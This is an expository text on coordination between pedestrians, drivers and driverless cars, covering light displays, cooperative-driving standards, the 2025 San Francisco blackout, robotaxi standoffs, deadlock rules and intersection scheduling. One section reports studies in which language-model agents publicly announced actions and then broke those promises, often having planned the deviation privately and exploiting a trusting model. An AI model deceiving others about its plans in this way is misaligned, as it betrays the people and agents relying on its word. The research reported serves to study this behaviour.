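Engineers have proposed replacing a driver's wave with an *external human–machine interface* (eHMI), such as a band of light around the car that pulses before the car yields. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, tested one in virtual reality. Forty people each took the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist, without being given any explanation of the light.

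In the driver's task, three cars met at a German junction without signs, where the traffic rules required each to wait for another. The automated car resolved the deadlock by letting the participant go.

| Average result | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Driver's time before entering the junction | 15.1 seconds | 13.8 seconds |
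| Cyclist's time before entering the junction | 18.8 seconds | 20.2 seconds |

The display made people feel much better, but its effect on coordination was small and mixed. Drivers saved just over a second, cyclists lost about as much, and pedestrians' times didn't change significantly. The participants were aged 21 to 30, and the light never gave a wrong signal.

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when a car's signal to pedestrians is wrong. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator. A consent form explained that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and for the first 36 crossings this was true. On the 37th, the band lit up but the car kept going at 48 km/h. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when it passed. Recklessness doesn't explain the result, because the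 researchers had already excluded seven others who kept walking in front of cars that showed no light. People had learned to rely on the light and stopped checking whether the car was slowing down. On the 50th crossing, the light was wrong again, and five people were on the road.

In another virtual-reality study that Lee and Domeyer describe, 3 of 31 participants crossed unsafely when a "yielding" display appeared on a car that didn't yield. None did so when the car had no display or a display showing only that it was automated.

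A display can mislead people even when it works as designed. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) reviews 54 papers on displays in traffic with several road users. The most common problem, found in 30 of the papers, was that people can't tell whom a message is for. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) cites an experiment with two pedestrians in which a general "yielding" message made participants more willing to cross even when the car was stopping for the other person. Conversely, in a shared-space study that Tran and colleagues review, most participants noticed the light but didn't think it was for them, although nobody else was there.

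Given the crosswalk payoffs from the previous section, a lit display alone is enough reason for a pedestrian to cross only if fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such displays are false for him. A light meant for somebody else counts as false, so this standard is very hard to meet on a busy street unless he also watches the car.

Designers could make the message more specific. People understand "Walk" faster than "Braking", but a car displaying "Walk" can't ensure that the next lane is clear. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) therefore advises against telling people what to do. It also recommends at most three messages, all consistent with the car's movement. Its 2018 and 2025 documents leave open whether cars need displays at all.

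Without a common set of symbols, people may have to learn a different set for each manufacturer. Even a single signal can have opposite meanings. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated the same pulsing light and fast sound as the best way to convey both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

Pedestrians may have more difficulty while only some cars have displays than once all cars do. In *Neuroergonomic Evaluation of Risk Warning eHMI Penetration Rates*, they had a higher mental workload and were less aware of the situation in mixed traffic. Eisele (2025), in *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, found across five experiments that speed and distance remain crucial cues, and that getting used to displays changes how people behave around ordinary cars. The evidence supports using displays to confirm what a car's movement already shows,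 but not to replace it.

### Machines reading machines

Two driverless cars can exchange exact positions and plans by radio. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2020), standard J3216 from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE, distinguishes four classes of cooperation. Most of the examples in the table come from the 2025 revision.

| Class | What the message contains | Example | Who decides |
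|---|---|---|---|
| A: status sharing | The present situation | A vehicle's position | Each vehicle |
| B: intent sharing | The sender's plan | A vehicle's planned path | Each vehicle |
| C: agreement seeking | A proposal for a joint plan | A coordinated merge | The vehicles together |
| D: prescriptive | An instruction | A roadside system directs a merge | The sender |

When two cars meet at the narrow crossing, class A gives each car the other's exact position, even round a corner, but each still has to predict what the other will do. Status messages can also cover people who carry no transmitter. Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry on *status sharing cooperation* gives the example of a roadside device that alerts nearby vehicles to a pedestrian approaching a crosswalk.

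In Class B, cars share their plans, but this doesn't settle which one goes first. If both report that they plan to yield, each can detect that they are stuck. If both then change their plans, they are on course to collide. Two cars running the same program could keep switching together, like the ball-collecting agents in the first section.

Class C cars resolve this by negotiating. One car proposes an order, and the other accepts it or proposes a different one. They still need a rule for when both propose at once. Class D cars follow an outside decision. The classes thus range from legibility through negotiation to central control, although a car that accepts instructions at one merge may decide everything else for itself.

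Central control also depends on agents being readable. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge directed by roadside equipment, which the merging vehicles support by sharing their status or seeking agreement among themselves. Without their positions, a controller could hardly direct them.

It is unclear how widely driverless cars use these messages in 2026. J3216 defines terms, which a car maker can adopt without using the messages. The 2024 merge document includes a procedure for proof-of-concept tests in simulation and on test tracks, but such tests do not establish routine use on public motorways. Driverless taxis certainly infer intentions from movement, as Waymo's do to judge whether a pedestrian means to cross.

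### False signals

A radio message takes almost no effort to send, whether it is true or false. Game theorists call such messages *cheap talk*. Whether to believe them depends on what the sender gains by being believed. At the crossing, each driver wants the other to do the opposite of what he himself plans to do, whether that is to go or to yield, so neither gains by lying about his plan.

Two cars may both announce that they are going, and each then has a motive to invent a reason for priority, such as having arrived first or taking a passenger to hospital. A network of selfish cars could therefore trust messages about plans more than messages about who deserves to go first, though faulty equipment could make either kind false.

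Movement is harder to fake because a misleading path adds distance. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the mathematics of legible motion to plan paths that head for a decoy before turning towards the real goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) had already extended this mathematics to deception. In the hall with two doors, a robot bound for the right-hand door could first head for a point 2 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. The observer would then give the left-hand door a probability of 72%. This trip is 1.57 metres longer than the direct one, whereas the honest detour added 0.63 metres. The extra distance is still a small drawback if the robot gains much from fooling the observer.

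Honest signals can also work against the sender. In the simulator study by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, people stepped out sooner when the display was on, and sooner still if it lit up before the car began to brake. Stepping out sooner saves time when the car was going to stop anyway, but the early signal also lets pedestrians who want to take advantage of cautious cars know sooner that they can.

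### Do language models do what they announce?

Agents built on language models can describe their plans in plain words, but those descriptions may not match what they do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned nine models public promises in six kinds of game, then let each model choose its action privately. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, usually to their own advantage. Most models' written reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. However, because the promises were assigned, the models might not have treated them as their own.

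*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed that problem by letting the agents make their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, five agents each wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

Honesty depended heavily on the game. Claude kept every promise in a game where the group's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. Llama broke 98.6% of its promises in the El Farol game, where going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than half the players go. El Farol is the game most like a crossing, because some players have to give way. In the games where models broke the most promises, their private plans had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time.

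Agents can break their promises and still cooperate. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. Agents in all-Llama groups usually announced that they would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4% of their promises but earned an average of 2.99 each, close to the 3.00 they would get if everyone always ordered the cheap dish.

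When different models were mixed, Llama tended to respond to others' announcements as if they were commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as nonbinding. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round, compared with 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, and they earned 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, because it saw everyone else's announcements first and relied on them, which made it easier to exploit.

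Claude and GPT agents, by contrast, learned to predict each other's orders. When one Claude agent played with four GPT agents, both models at first announced "cheap" and ordered "expensive" about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing "expensive", and the trust scores they gave each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. But they kept ordering the expensive dish, and each still earned 2.00 a round. Predicting each other's orders made no one better off because honest announcements don't change the incentive to order the expensive dish.

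At a crossing, knowing the other side's plan is more useful, because each agent wants to choose the opposite action. The payoff gaps between models were indeed much smaller in El Farol than in the Diner's Dilemma. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. They told every agent to maximise its own outcome and asked separately what it would do and what it would announce, which may have encouraged lying. They recommend testing the combination of models that will be deployed, because a model's behaviour among copies of itself poorly predicts how well it will do among other models.

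## Driverless fleets: blackouts and standoffs

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. The blackout was similar to the signal removals in Philadelphia and Portishead, except that it was unplanned and hundreds of the cars driving in the area were Waymo's driverless taxis, running the same software.

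The cars' software already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as American drivers are supposed to do. But when the software was uncertain how to proceed, the car could request *remote assistance*, in which human staff answer its questions. The car then stayed where it was until somebody replied. Staff in a central office could therefore end up making a decision that the rule left to the cars at the junction.

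### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's driverless taxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were dark from noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

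The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or by other drivers, so not all of these stops happened at dark signals. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

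The rule worked most of the time, but a few blocked streets can do serious harm. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. In its filing, Waymo declined to speculate about the responders' experience and mentioned only two cars that responders had moved themselves. The surge also delayed answers on the company's hotline for first responders, and city officials complained that one response took almost an hour.

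SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably a count of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area and they averaged nearly two stops each. Its figure of at least 63 retrievals does fit Waymo's filing, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

It's unclear how much of the traffic jam the fleet caused. A junction where cars take turns can handle far fewer of them than one with a working signal, so human drivers would have formed long queues anyway. Police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, and the city advised people to stay at home.

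### How the backlog grew

If cars send λ requests a minute and staff can answer μ, the backlog grows by λ − μ every minute while λ exceeds μ. After t minutes, (λ − μ)t cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait (λ − μ)t/μ minutes.

Waymo hasn't published its request rates, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the cars reach 20 dark signals a minute and ask for confirmation at one in ten, which makes 2 requests a minute. Six assistants who need two minutes for each request can answer 3 a minute, so waits stay short. If the cars start asking at one signal in five, they make 4 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by one car a minute. The real surge in requests began at about sunset, which may have made dark junctions harder to judge, though Waymo doesn't give this explanation.

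| Time since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 | 3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 30 | 10 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 55 | 18 minutes |

The last row covers the time between the real surge and the suspension of service. Two more assistants would have stopped the backlog from growing, so a small staff shortage can produce very long waits if it lasts an hour.

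Stuck cars can also create more requests by blocking other cars. If each waiting car in the example caused one extra request every 50 minutes, after 55 minutes about 100 cars would be waiting instead of 55. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suspected, but had not confirmed, that a poor system for sorting requests had made the delays worse. For example, if three robotaxis are stuck in a line and staff answer the rear two first, neither can move. To choose the right car, staff need a view of the whole street, which they may lack if the company treats each car as independent.

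A blackout is so difficult for Waymo because it has few assistants for the number of cars that need help. In February 2026, it had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. If an answer takes two minutes and all the cars are on the road, each car can ask about once every 86 minutes before the assistants are fully occupied. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when the cars' problems are mostly unrelated. But *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) points out that Waymo deploys its cars only in fleets. In a blackout, a large part of the fleet needs help with the same problem at the same time.

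The harm also depends on where a car waits. A backlog of 55 cars parked at the kerb would inconvenience their passengers but wouldn't block an ambulance. According to Smith, a car that waits for help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop, arguably belongs in Level 3 of the standard scale of driving automation. Cars at that level need a person ready to take over, while Level 4 cars must reach a safe state by themselves.

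### One notice for the whole fleet

Waymo introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars, and acknowledged after the blackout that the procedure no longer suited a fleet of this size. It has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often.

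A notice helps because a car that sees no light can't otherwise be sure whether the signal is dark or it has failed to see a lit one. The difference matters because cross traffic with a green light won't stop. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that a car misses a lit signal on one approach in 10,000, perhaps because of low sun. A car that sees no light then has about an even chance of facing a dark signal, so asking a person is sensible. If it knows from a notice that nine in ten signals in the area are dark, the probability rises to 99.999%.

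The central office now supplies a fact that all the cars need, and the cars at each junction still decide who goes first by order of arrival. One notice serves the whole district, however many junctions it has. In the queue example, if the cars sent requests at one signal in twenty instead of one in five, requests would fall from 4 a minute to 1, and the six assistants would clear the 55 waiting cars in less than half an hour.

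But the notice has to be accurate. If nobody withdraws it when power returns, a car that fails to detect a lit signal will be far too confident that the signal is dark. The notice also has to reach the cars, and Smith points out that the robotaxis couldn't have received any help if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications. A notice sent before the connection failed would still be useful, but a car that needs an answer at every junction would be stuck at the next one.

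Knowing about a blackout doesn't prevent jams that have other causes. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). By August the company was operating in 15 US cities, and its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

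### Standoffs between driverless cars

Driverless cars can also get stuck when the power is on and there is hardly any traffic. Two weeks before the blackout, three Waymos blocked a narrow dead-end street in San Francisco's North Beach. Two had touched, and the third, coming the other way, had stopped in front of them. None backed up, according to InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!*. Residents couldn't get out of their driveways, and Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reports that the standoff ended only when a Waymo employee arrived. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reports that the company called it a learning opportunity.

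This incident shows that sharing one company's software isn't enough to get cars out of each other's way. It is a less clear example of cars yielding to each other than the Waymo standoff of 2024, because two cars that have touched may stay put for safety reasons.

In October 2026, bystanders in Austin, Texas, filmed a standoff between a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi. Herger (2026) calls it the first three-way showdown on film in *First Robotaxi Triell*. He thinks it happened because developers trained these cars to deal with human drivers, and the cars now meet other robotaxis, which behave differently.

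The street was narrow, with parked cars on both sides. A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), cites the person filming as saying that the Waymo kept inching forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, but repeated manoeuvres didn't free them. It also says that the three companies' cars could not communicate with each other.

In the two-car crossing game, one solution is for one car to go while the other gives way. That wasn't enough in Austin, perhaps because the Cybercab had nowhere to pull in, or because the Zoox would have had to move too. A second Austin case began when a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*.

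These cases come from bystanders' videos, and people share a funny standoff far more readily than an uneventful meeting. Waymo alone provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so standoffs that attract attention must be rare. They could become more common as fleets grow, because doubling the number of robotaxis in a district roughly quadruples the meetings between them if they keep driving in the same way.

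### How to break a tie

Computer scientists have long studied *deadlock*, because programs that share a printer or a file can block each other in the same way. Deadlock requires four conditions, and each has a counterpart on a narrow street. Only one car can occupy a stretch of road at a time. Each car keeps its stretch while it waits for the next. Nobody can force a car to give up its place. Finally, the cars wait for each other in a circle, so that A waits for B and B waits for A, directly or through other cars.

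Removing any one of these conditions ends the deadlock. A car that reverses gives up its stretch of road. An employee or police officer can also force a car to give up its place by moving it, which is how the North Beach standoff ended. A rule about which car goes first prevents the circle from forming, if the cars have room to follow it.

Without such a rule, identical cautious cars can't resolve a standoff by waiting longer. If two cars both use the policy "wait three seconds, then go if the other car is still waiting", they start together, see each other move, stop and begin counting again. Programmers therefore have to make the cars behave differently from each other.

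*Random delay* is one way to do this. Each car picks a random waiting time between 0 and T seconds and starts when that time is up, unless another car has already moved. If a car needs r seconds to notice that another has started, the attempt succeeds only when the two shortest waiting times are at least r seconds apart. With n cars, the probability of success is (1 − r/T)^n. The table assumes r is one second.

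| Longest possible wait (T) | Failed attempts, two cars | Failed attempts, three cars | Average wait before the first of two cars starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 75% | 88% | 0.7 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 36% | 49% | 1.7 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 19% | 27% | 3.3 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 10% | 14% | 6.7 seconds |

If the cars draw their random waits from a 10-second range, two cars fail twice in a row less than 4% of the time. A failure should mean only that both cars roll forward slightly and stop again, so the method suits low speeds. Companies don't have to agree on whose car matters more, and the method would help even if only one of the two cars used it. But the random draws must be independent, because two cars whose programs generate the same sequence of "random" numbers would stay stuck.

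A *fixed ranking*, such as always letting the car with the lower number plate go first, avoids the wasted attempts. This is unfair to cars with high numbers, though reversing the order every other day would fix that. The harder problem is that the ranking has to be common knowledge, even among cars from rival companies.

On a street lined with parked cars, the ranking should also determine which car reverses. A sensible rule would choose the car closest to a passing place and use the number plates only to break a tie. Each car would then need to know how far both cars are from a passing place. They could exchange this information by message and agree on an order, as long as they also have a rule for choosing between conflicting plans.

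Waymo could introduce any of these methods for its own cars in a software update, or let its staff direct them as a group, but no company can do this with a rival's cars. Human assistants may not be able to resolve a standoff between cars from different companies either, if each assistant can advise only their own company's car. Cars from different companies therefore need a common rule, which the companies or a regulator would have to set.

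### When a person overrides the signal

A police officer's directions override both a traffic light and the four-way-stop rule at a dark junction. So during the San Francisco blackout, the correct rule depended on whether an officer had taken over the junction. A power-outage notice sent to a car doesn't include that information. It could do harm if it caused the car to give the four-way-stop rule so much weight that it ignored somebody in the road holding up a hand.

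Driverless cars have difficulty recognising who has the authority to direct them. If a car obeys anyone who waves, any prankster can control it, but if it waits until it is certain, it may fail to move when an officer tells it to. Remote assistants can often tell an officer from a bystander, but they are most likely to have a backlog during an emergency.

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo and emergency officials both confirmed this. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes a video in which the car inches forward without clearing the way. An officer appears to talk to the company through the car's speaker, then gets in and drives it off. Waymo said that the car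 had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and that the officer had assisted. Both accounts could be true, since a car partway through a U-turn can block the whole road.

It is also unclear how much authority a remote assistant has over the car. Waymo describes the assistants' information as just one more input to the software. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has taken over part of the driving. Smith speculates that in the blackout the cars may instead have rejected everything the assistants recommended. Whether or not he is right, a fleet needs a settled order of authority, and a car should obey an officer standing in a junction even when its software is uncertain about the junction.

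California's AB 1777 governs how driverless cars interact with first responders. City officials expect Waymo to comply with the law's provisions on *geofences*, digital boundaries that keep the cars out of an emergency scene. An official can then reach a whole fleet at once, without any car having to interpret a gesture. This is central control limited to a small area and a short time. Its success depends on how quickly the company acts on the boundary, which is why San Francisco's complaint about slow replies matters.

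### Regulators and companies in 2026

After the blackout, the California commission asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, why, and what the company had done in response. Waymo answered in the January filing, arguing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules. It said it had already identified improvements and that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully.

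Waymo was more apologetic at a San Francisco hearing on 2 March. It agreed with officials that first responders too often had to remove disabled cars. But it declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The worldwide figure of 70 assistants for 3,000 cars doesn't show how many were free to help San Francisco on the night of the blackout.

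Senator Edward Markey (2026) questioned seven autonomous-vehicle companies about remote assistance, and all refused to say how often their staff intervene. On 31 March he asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, to investigate. Axios reports in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that Waymo was the only one of the seven to use assistants based overseas. For emergencies, though, the rate of requests matters more than where the staff are, because without it outsiders can't work out how large a surge a company could handle.

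Emergency officials told NHTSA in the spring that Waymo's cars were getting worse. In *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, the head of San Francisco's fire department says that the cars now frequently block its stations and that "their default is to freeze". The city's emergency director says that problems that had improved are returning. Their accounts don't include rates, and a larger fleet would cause more incidents even if each car had stayed the same. But for a fire crew, the total number of blocked stations matters more than the number per mile driven.

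On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The agency had documented cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that emergencies are rare "edge cases" and called the problem a functional insufficiency. He gave the companies until the end of the month to meet with the agency and present solutions.

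The letter named no companies and set no specific penalties, but Morrison warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against developers that didn't address significant safety concerns. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that a Waymo partly blocked fire trucks' route to a burning apartment building in Dallas in May. NHTSA says in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has begun work on national performance standards for driverless cars and on its first major guidance for their developers since 2017.

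Cities often experience these failures most directly but have little power to prevent them. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, and when the Austin shooting happened, new state rules weren't due to take effect until May (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Austin could train its responders to deal with a stuck robotaxi but couldn't require the company to keep enough staff on duty.

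A state regulator's intervention can affect driverless cars well beyond that state. On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets across the country after two traffic incidents prompted California regulators to step in (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).

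## Central scheduling and rules designed in advance

In the Austin standoff, each robotaxi chose its own moves, and nobody planned for all three together. A central scheduler can do that. It can also send some agents on routes they wouldn't have chosen, which sometimes shortens the average journey. Game theorists have measured the size of this benefit.

### The price of anarchy

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Many drivers travel between two towns, and each can take a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. Since the narrow road never takes more than an hour, drivers who think only of their own travel time all take it, so x is 1 and every trip takes an hour.

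If a planner sends a share x of the drivers along the narrow road, the average journey takes x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² − x + 1 hours. The lowest average is 3/4 of an hour, when x is 1/2. The *price of anarchy* is the quantity being minimised (here, average journey time) in the worst equilibrium when all agents choose for themselves, divided by its lowest possible value. In this example it is 1 ÷ 3/4, or 4/3.

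Under the planner's split, the drivers on the wide road still take an hour, so they are no worse off than before. But any of them could save half an hour by switching, so the split isn't an equilibrium. A toll on the narrow road that drivers dislike as much as half an hour's delay would make it one, because the two roads would then be equally attractive when half the drivers use each. The toll is an explicit rule that works without anyone directing individual cars.

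Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst ratio for a road network of any size or shape, as *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) recounts. The theorem assumes that each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. It also assumes very many drivers, each too small to affect the traffic alone, who all take their quickest route.

The first assumption matters because real roads often flow freely until they are nearly full. Suppose the narrow road takes x⁴ hours instead of x. Selfish drivers still all take it and need an hour. The best split now puts 67% of them on it, for an average of 0.465 hours, so the ratio rises to 2.15. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases, as *Resource Augmentation* (2020) explains. The theorem also concerns the average journey. For the longest journeys, the ratio can be arbitrarily large even with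 linear travel times, according to a proof cited in *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021).

Giving agents more freedom can make all of them slower. In an example by the mathematician Dietrich Braess, drivers choose between two routes. Each route combines a road that always takes an hour with one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of all drivers using it. Half the drivers take each route, and the journey takes an hour and a half. Adding an instant link between the routes lets drivers combine the two variable roads. Neither of these ever takes more than an hour, so everyone uses both, and the journey takes two hours. A controller could restore the original journey time by closing the link.

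These are worst cases. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate that the ratio for Singapore is at most 1.11 to 1.22. On that estimate, perfect central routing would cut total travel time by at most 10–18%.

A rule that the designer fixes in advance can capture part of this saving. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, 2012) studies rules that slow down some roads, and it includes the added delay in the total travel time. For two parallel roads, the paper's best rule keeps that total within about 1.19 times the optimum, even though the designer doesn't know how many drivers will come. A controller who knew the number could reach the optimum by capping the traffic on each road at its best share, so the remaining gap reflects the benefit of up-to-date information.

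### Booking space in a junction

Poor route choices cause delays, but a scheduler at a junction also has to prevent collisions. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, designed a system in which driverless cars book their passage by radio. A computer at each junction, the *intersection manager*, handles the bookings in four steps.

1. The approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its intended turn, its size and its ability to accelerate and brake.
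2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across it, noting which tiles the car would occupy at each moment. It adds a margin in case the car is early, late or slightly off its line.
3. If no other car has booked any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager books them and sends a confirmation that fixes the car's timing, lane and acceleration. Otherwise it refuses.
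4. A refused car slows down and tries again. It may not enter without a booking.

Dresner and Stone's system gives each junction its own central controller, but each car still steers itself. They rejected using one computer for a whole city because its failure would affect too many cars.

Their first version produced a deadlock of its own. Cars had to cross at a constant speed, so a car that had slowed down after a refusal also crossed slowly. It held its tiles for longer, so the next car was more likely to be refused. In heavy traffic, the junction eventually became blocked. Letting cars accelerate inside the junction solved this. Cars further back in a lane also booked tiles that the car at the front needed, even though they couldn't get past it. The manager now uses each car's requested arrival time and speed to estimate how far away it is, and gives preference to the one in front.

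In a simulation with one lane in each direction and about one car arriving per second, cars arrived faster than any of the traffic lights could handle. The booking system's average delay was less than a tenth of a second with a grid of four tiles. At a larger junction with three lanes in each direction, the delay reached about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic, while a simulated stop sign added about 3 seconds even in light traffic. But the simulated lights ran on fixed cycles, and lights that respond to traffic would have been a stronger baseline.

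Tachet, Santi and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems*, used queueing theory to give the idea a firmer mathematical basis. They compared a fixed-cycle signal with two ways of assigning time slots where two single-lane roads cross. The first serves cars in order of arrival, while the second collects requests into batches and lets the cars from one road through together before those from the other.

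| Cars arriving per second | Average delay, signal | Average delay, order of arrival | Average delay, batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.45 seconds | 1.05 seconds | 0.95 seconds |
| 0.40 | 10.13 seconds | 2.12 seconds | 1.63 seconds |
| 0.49 | 99.76 seconds | 5.06 seconds | 2.57 seconds |

The signal looks especially bad in the last row because 0.49 cars per second is close to its capacity. In lighter traffic, the slots save about four seconds per car.

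Serving cars in order of arrival hardly increased the junction's capacity, while serving them in batches could double it. Two cars from the same road can follow each other closely, but a car from the other road has to stay a full stopping distance behind, so each switch between roads loses about 1.5 seconds. That is much less than the 5 to 8 seconds a signal loses when it changes, but the delay recurs often when cars are served one by one. All-way stops have a similar weakness in heavy traffic.

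Dresner and Stone also served cars in order of arrival, yet their junction handled traffic that overwhelmed the signals. This is probably because they let crossing cars pass much closer together, relying on each car to keep to its booking. Some of their advantage therefore depends on how much risk people will accept from cars that miss their bookings. Slots also have a limit, which was between 650 and 750 vehicles an hour per lane in the simulation in *Basic Simulation Environment for Highly Customized Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Kinematic Scenarios*.

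Scheduling by order of arrival ignores urgency. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) explores a market-based alternative, but notes that order of arrival needs the least information. *LIDSA* (2026) also criticises booking systems for ignoring intentions and priorities, and proposes a controller that considers them.

### When some cars have human drivers

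Human drivers can't book tiles by radio or time their arrival to a fraction of a second, so they would wait at the junction forever if the manager only took bookings. Dresner and Stone therefore kept traffic lights for them. The manager treats as occupied every tile that a car with a green or yellow light could use, even if no such car is there. A driverless car can go through a red light if it has booked a path through the remaining tiles.

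When half the cars had human drivers, the lights gave green to one direction at a time, much as some ordinary signals do. Human drivers waited no longer than they would have with ordinary lights, and driverless cars waited slightly less. Waiting times fell sharply only when almost all the cars were driverless. The manager could then give green to a single lane at a time, which left most of the junction free for bookings.

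With 5% human drivers, that change sharply reduced the average delay, but in light traffic the humans waited longer than at an ordinary signal. Dresner and Stone consider this worthwhile because many more people gain than lose. They suggest that pedestrians and cyclists could use push-button crossings, but their simulations include neither group, so the reported delays don't account for these crossings.

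### Junctions without a manager

Traffic signals can coordinate across a city without a central computer. Instead of following a timetable, a *self-organising signal* measures the traffic on its own approaches and gives green to the street where it can clear the most cars per second. Suppose the street with the green light has one car 6 seconds away, and five cars are waiting on the other street. Staying green clears one car in 6 seconds, or 0.17 per second. If changing the lights takes 4 seconds and each waiting car needs 2, the signal can clear five cars in 14 seconds, or 0.36 per second, so it changes. A maximum waiting time limits how long drivers on quiet streets wait at a red light.

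Each green light sends a group of cars towards the next junction, where another signal detects them. The timing of neighbouring signals can become coordinated this way without anyone planning it. For a driver this is still central control, because the signal controls who goes, but the pattern of green lights across the city is emergent coordination.

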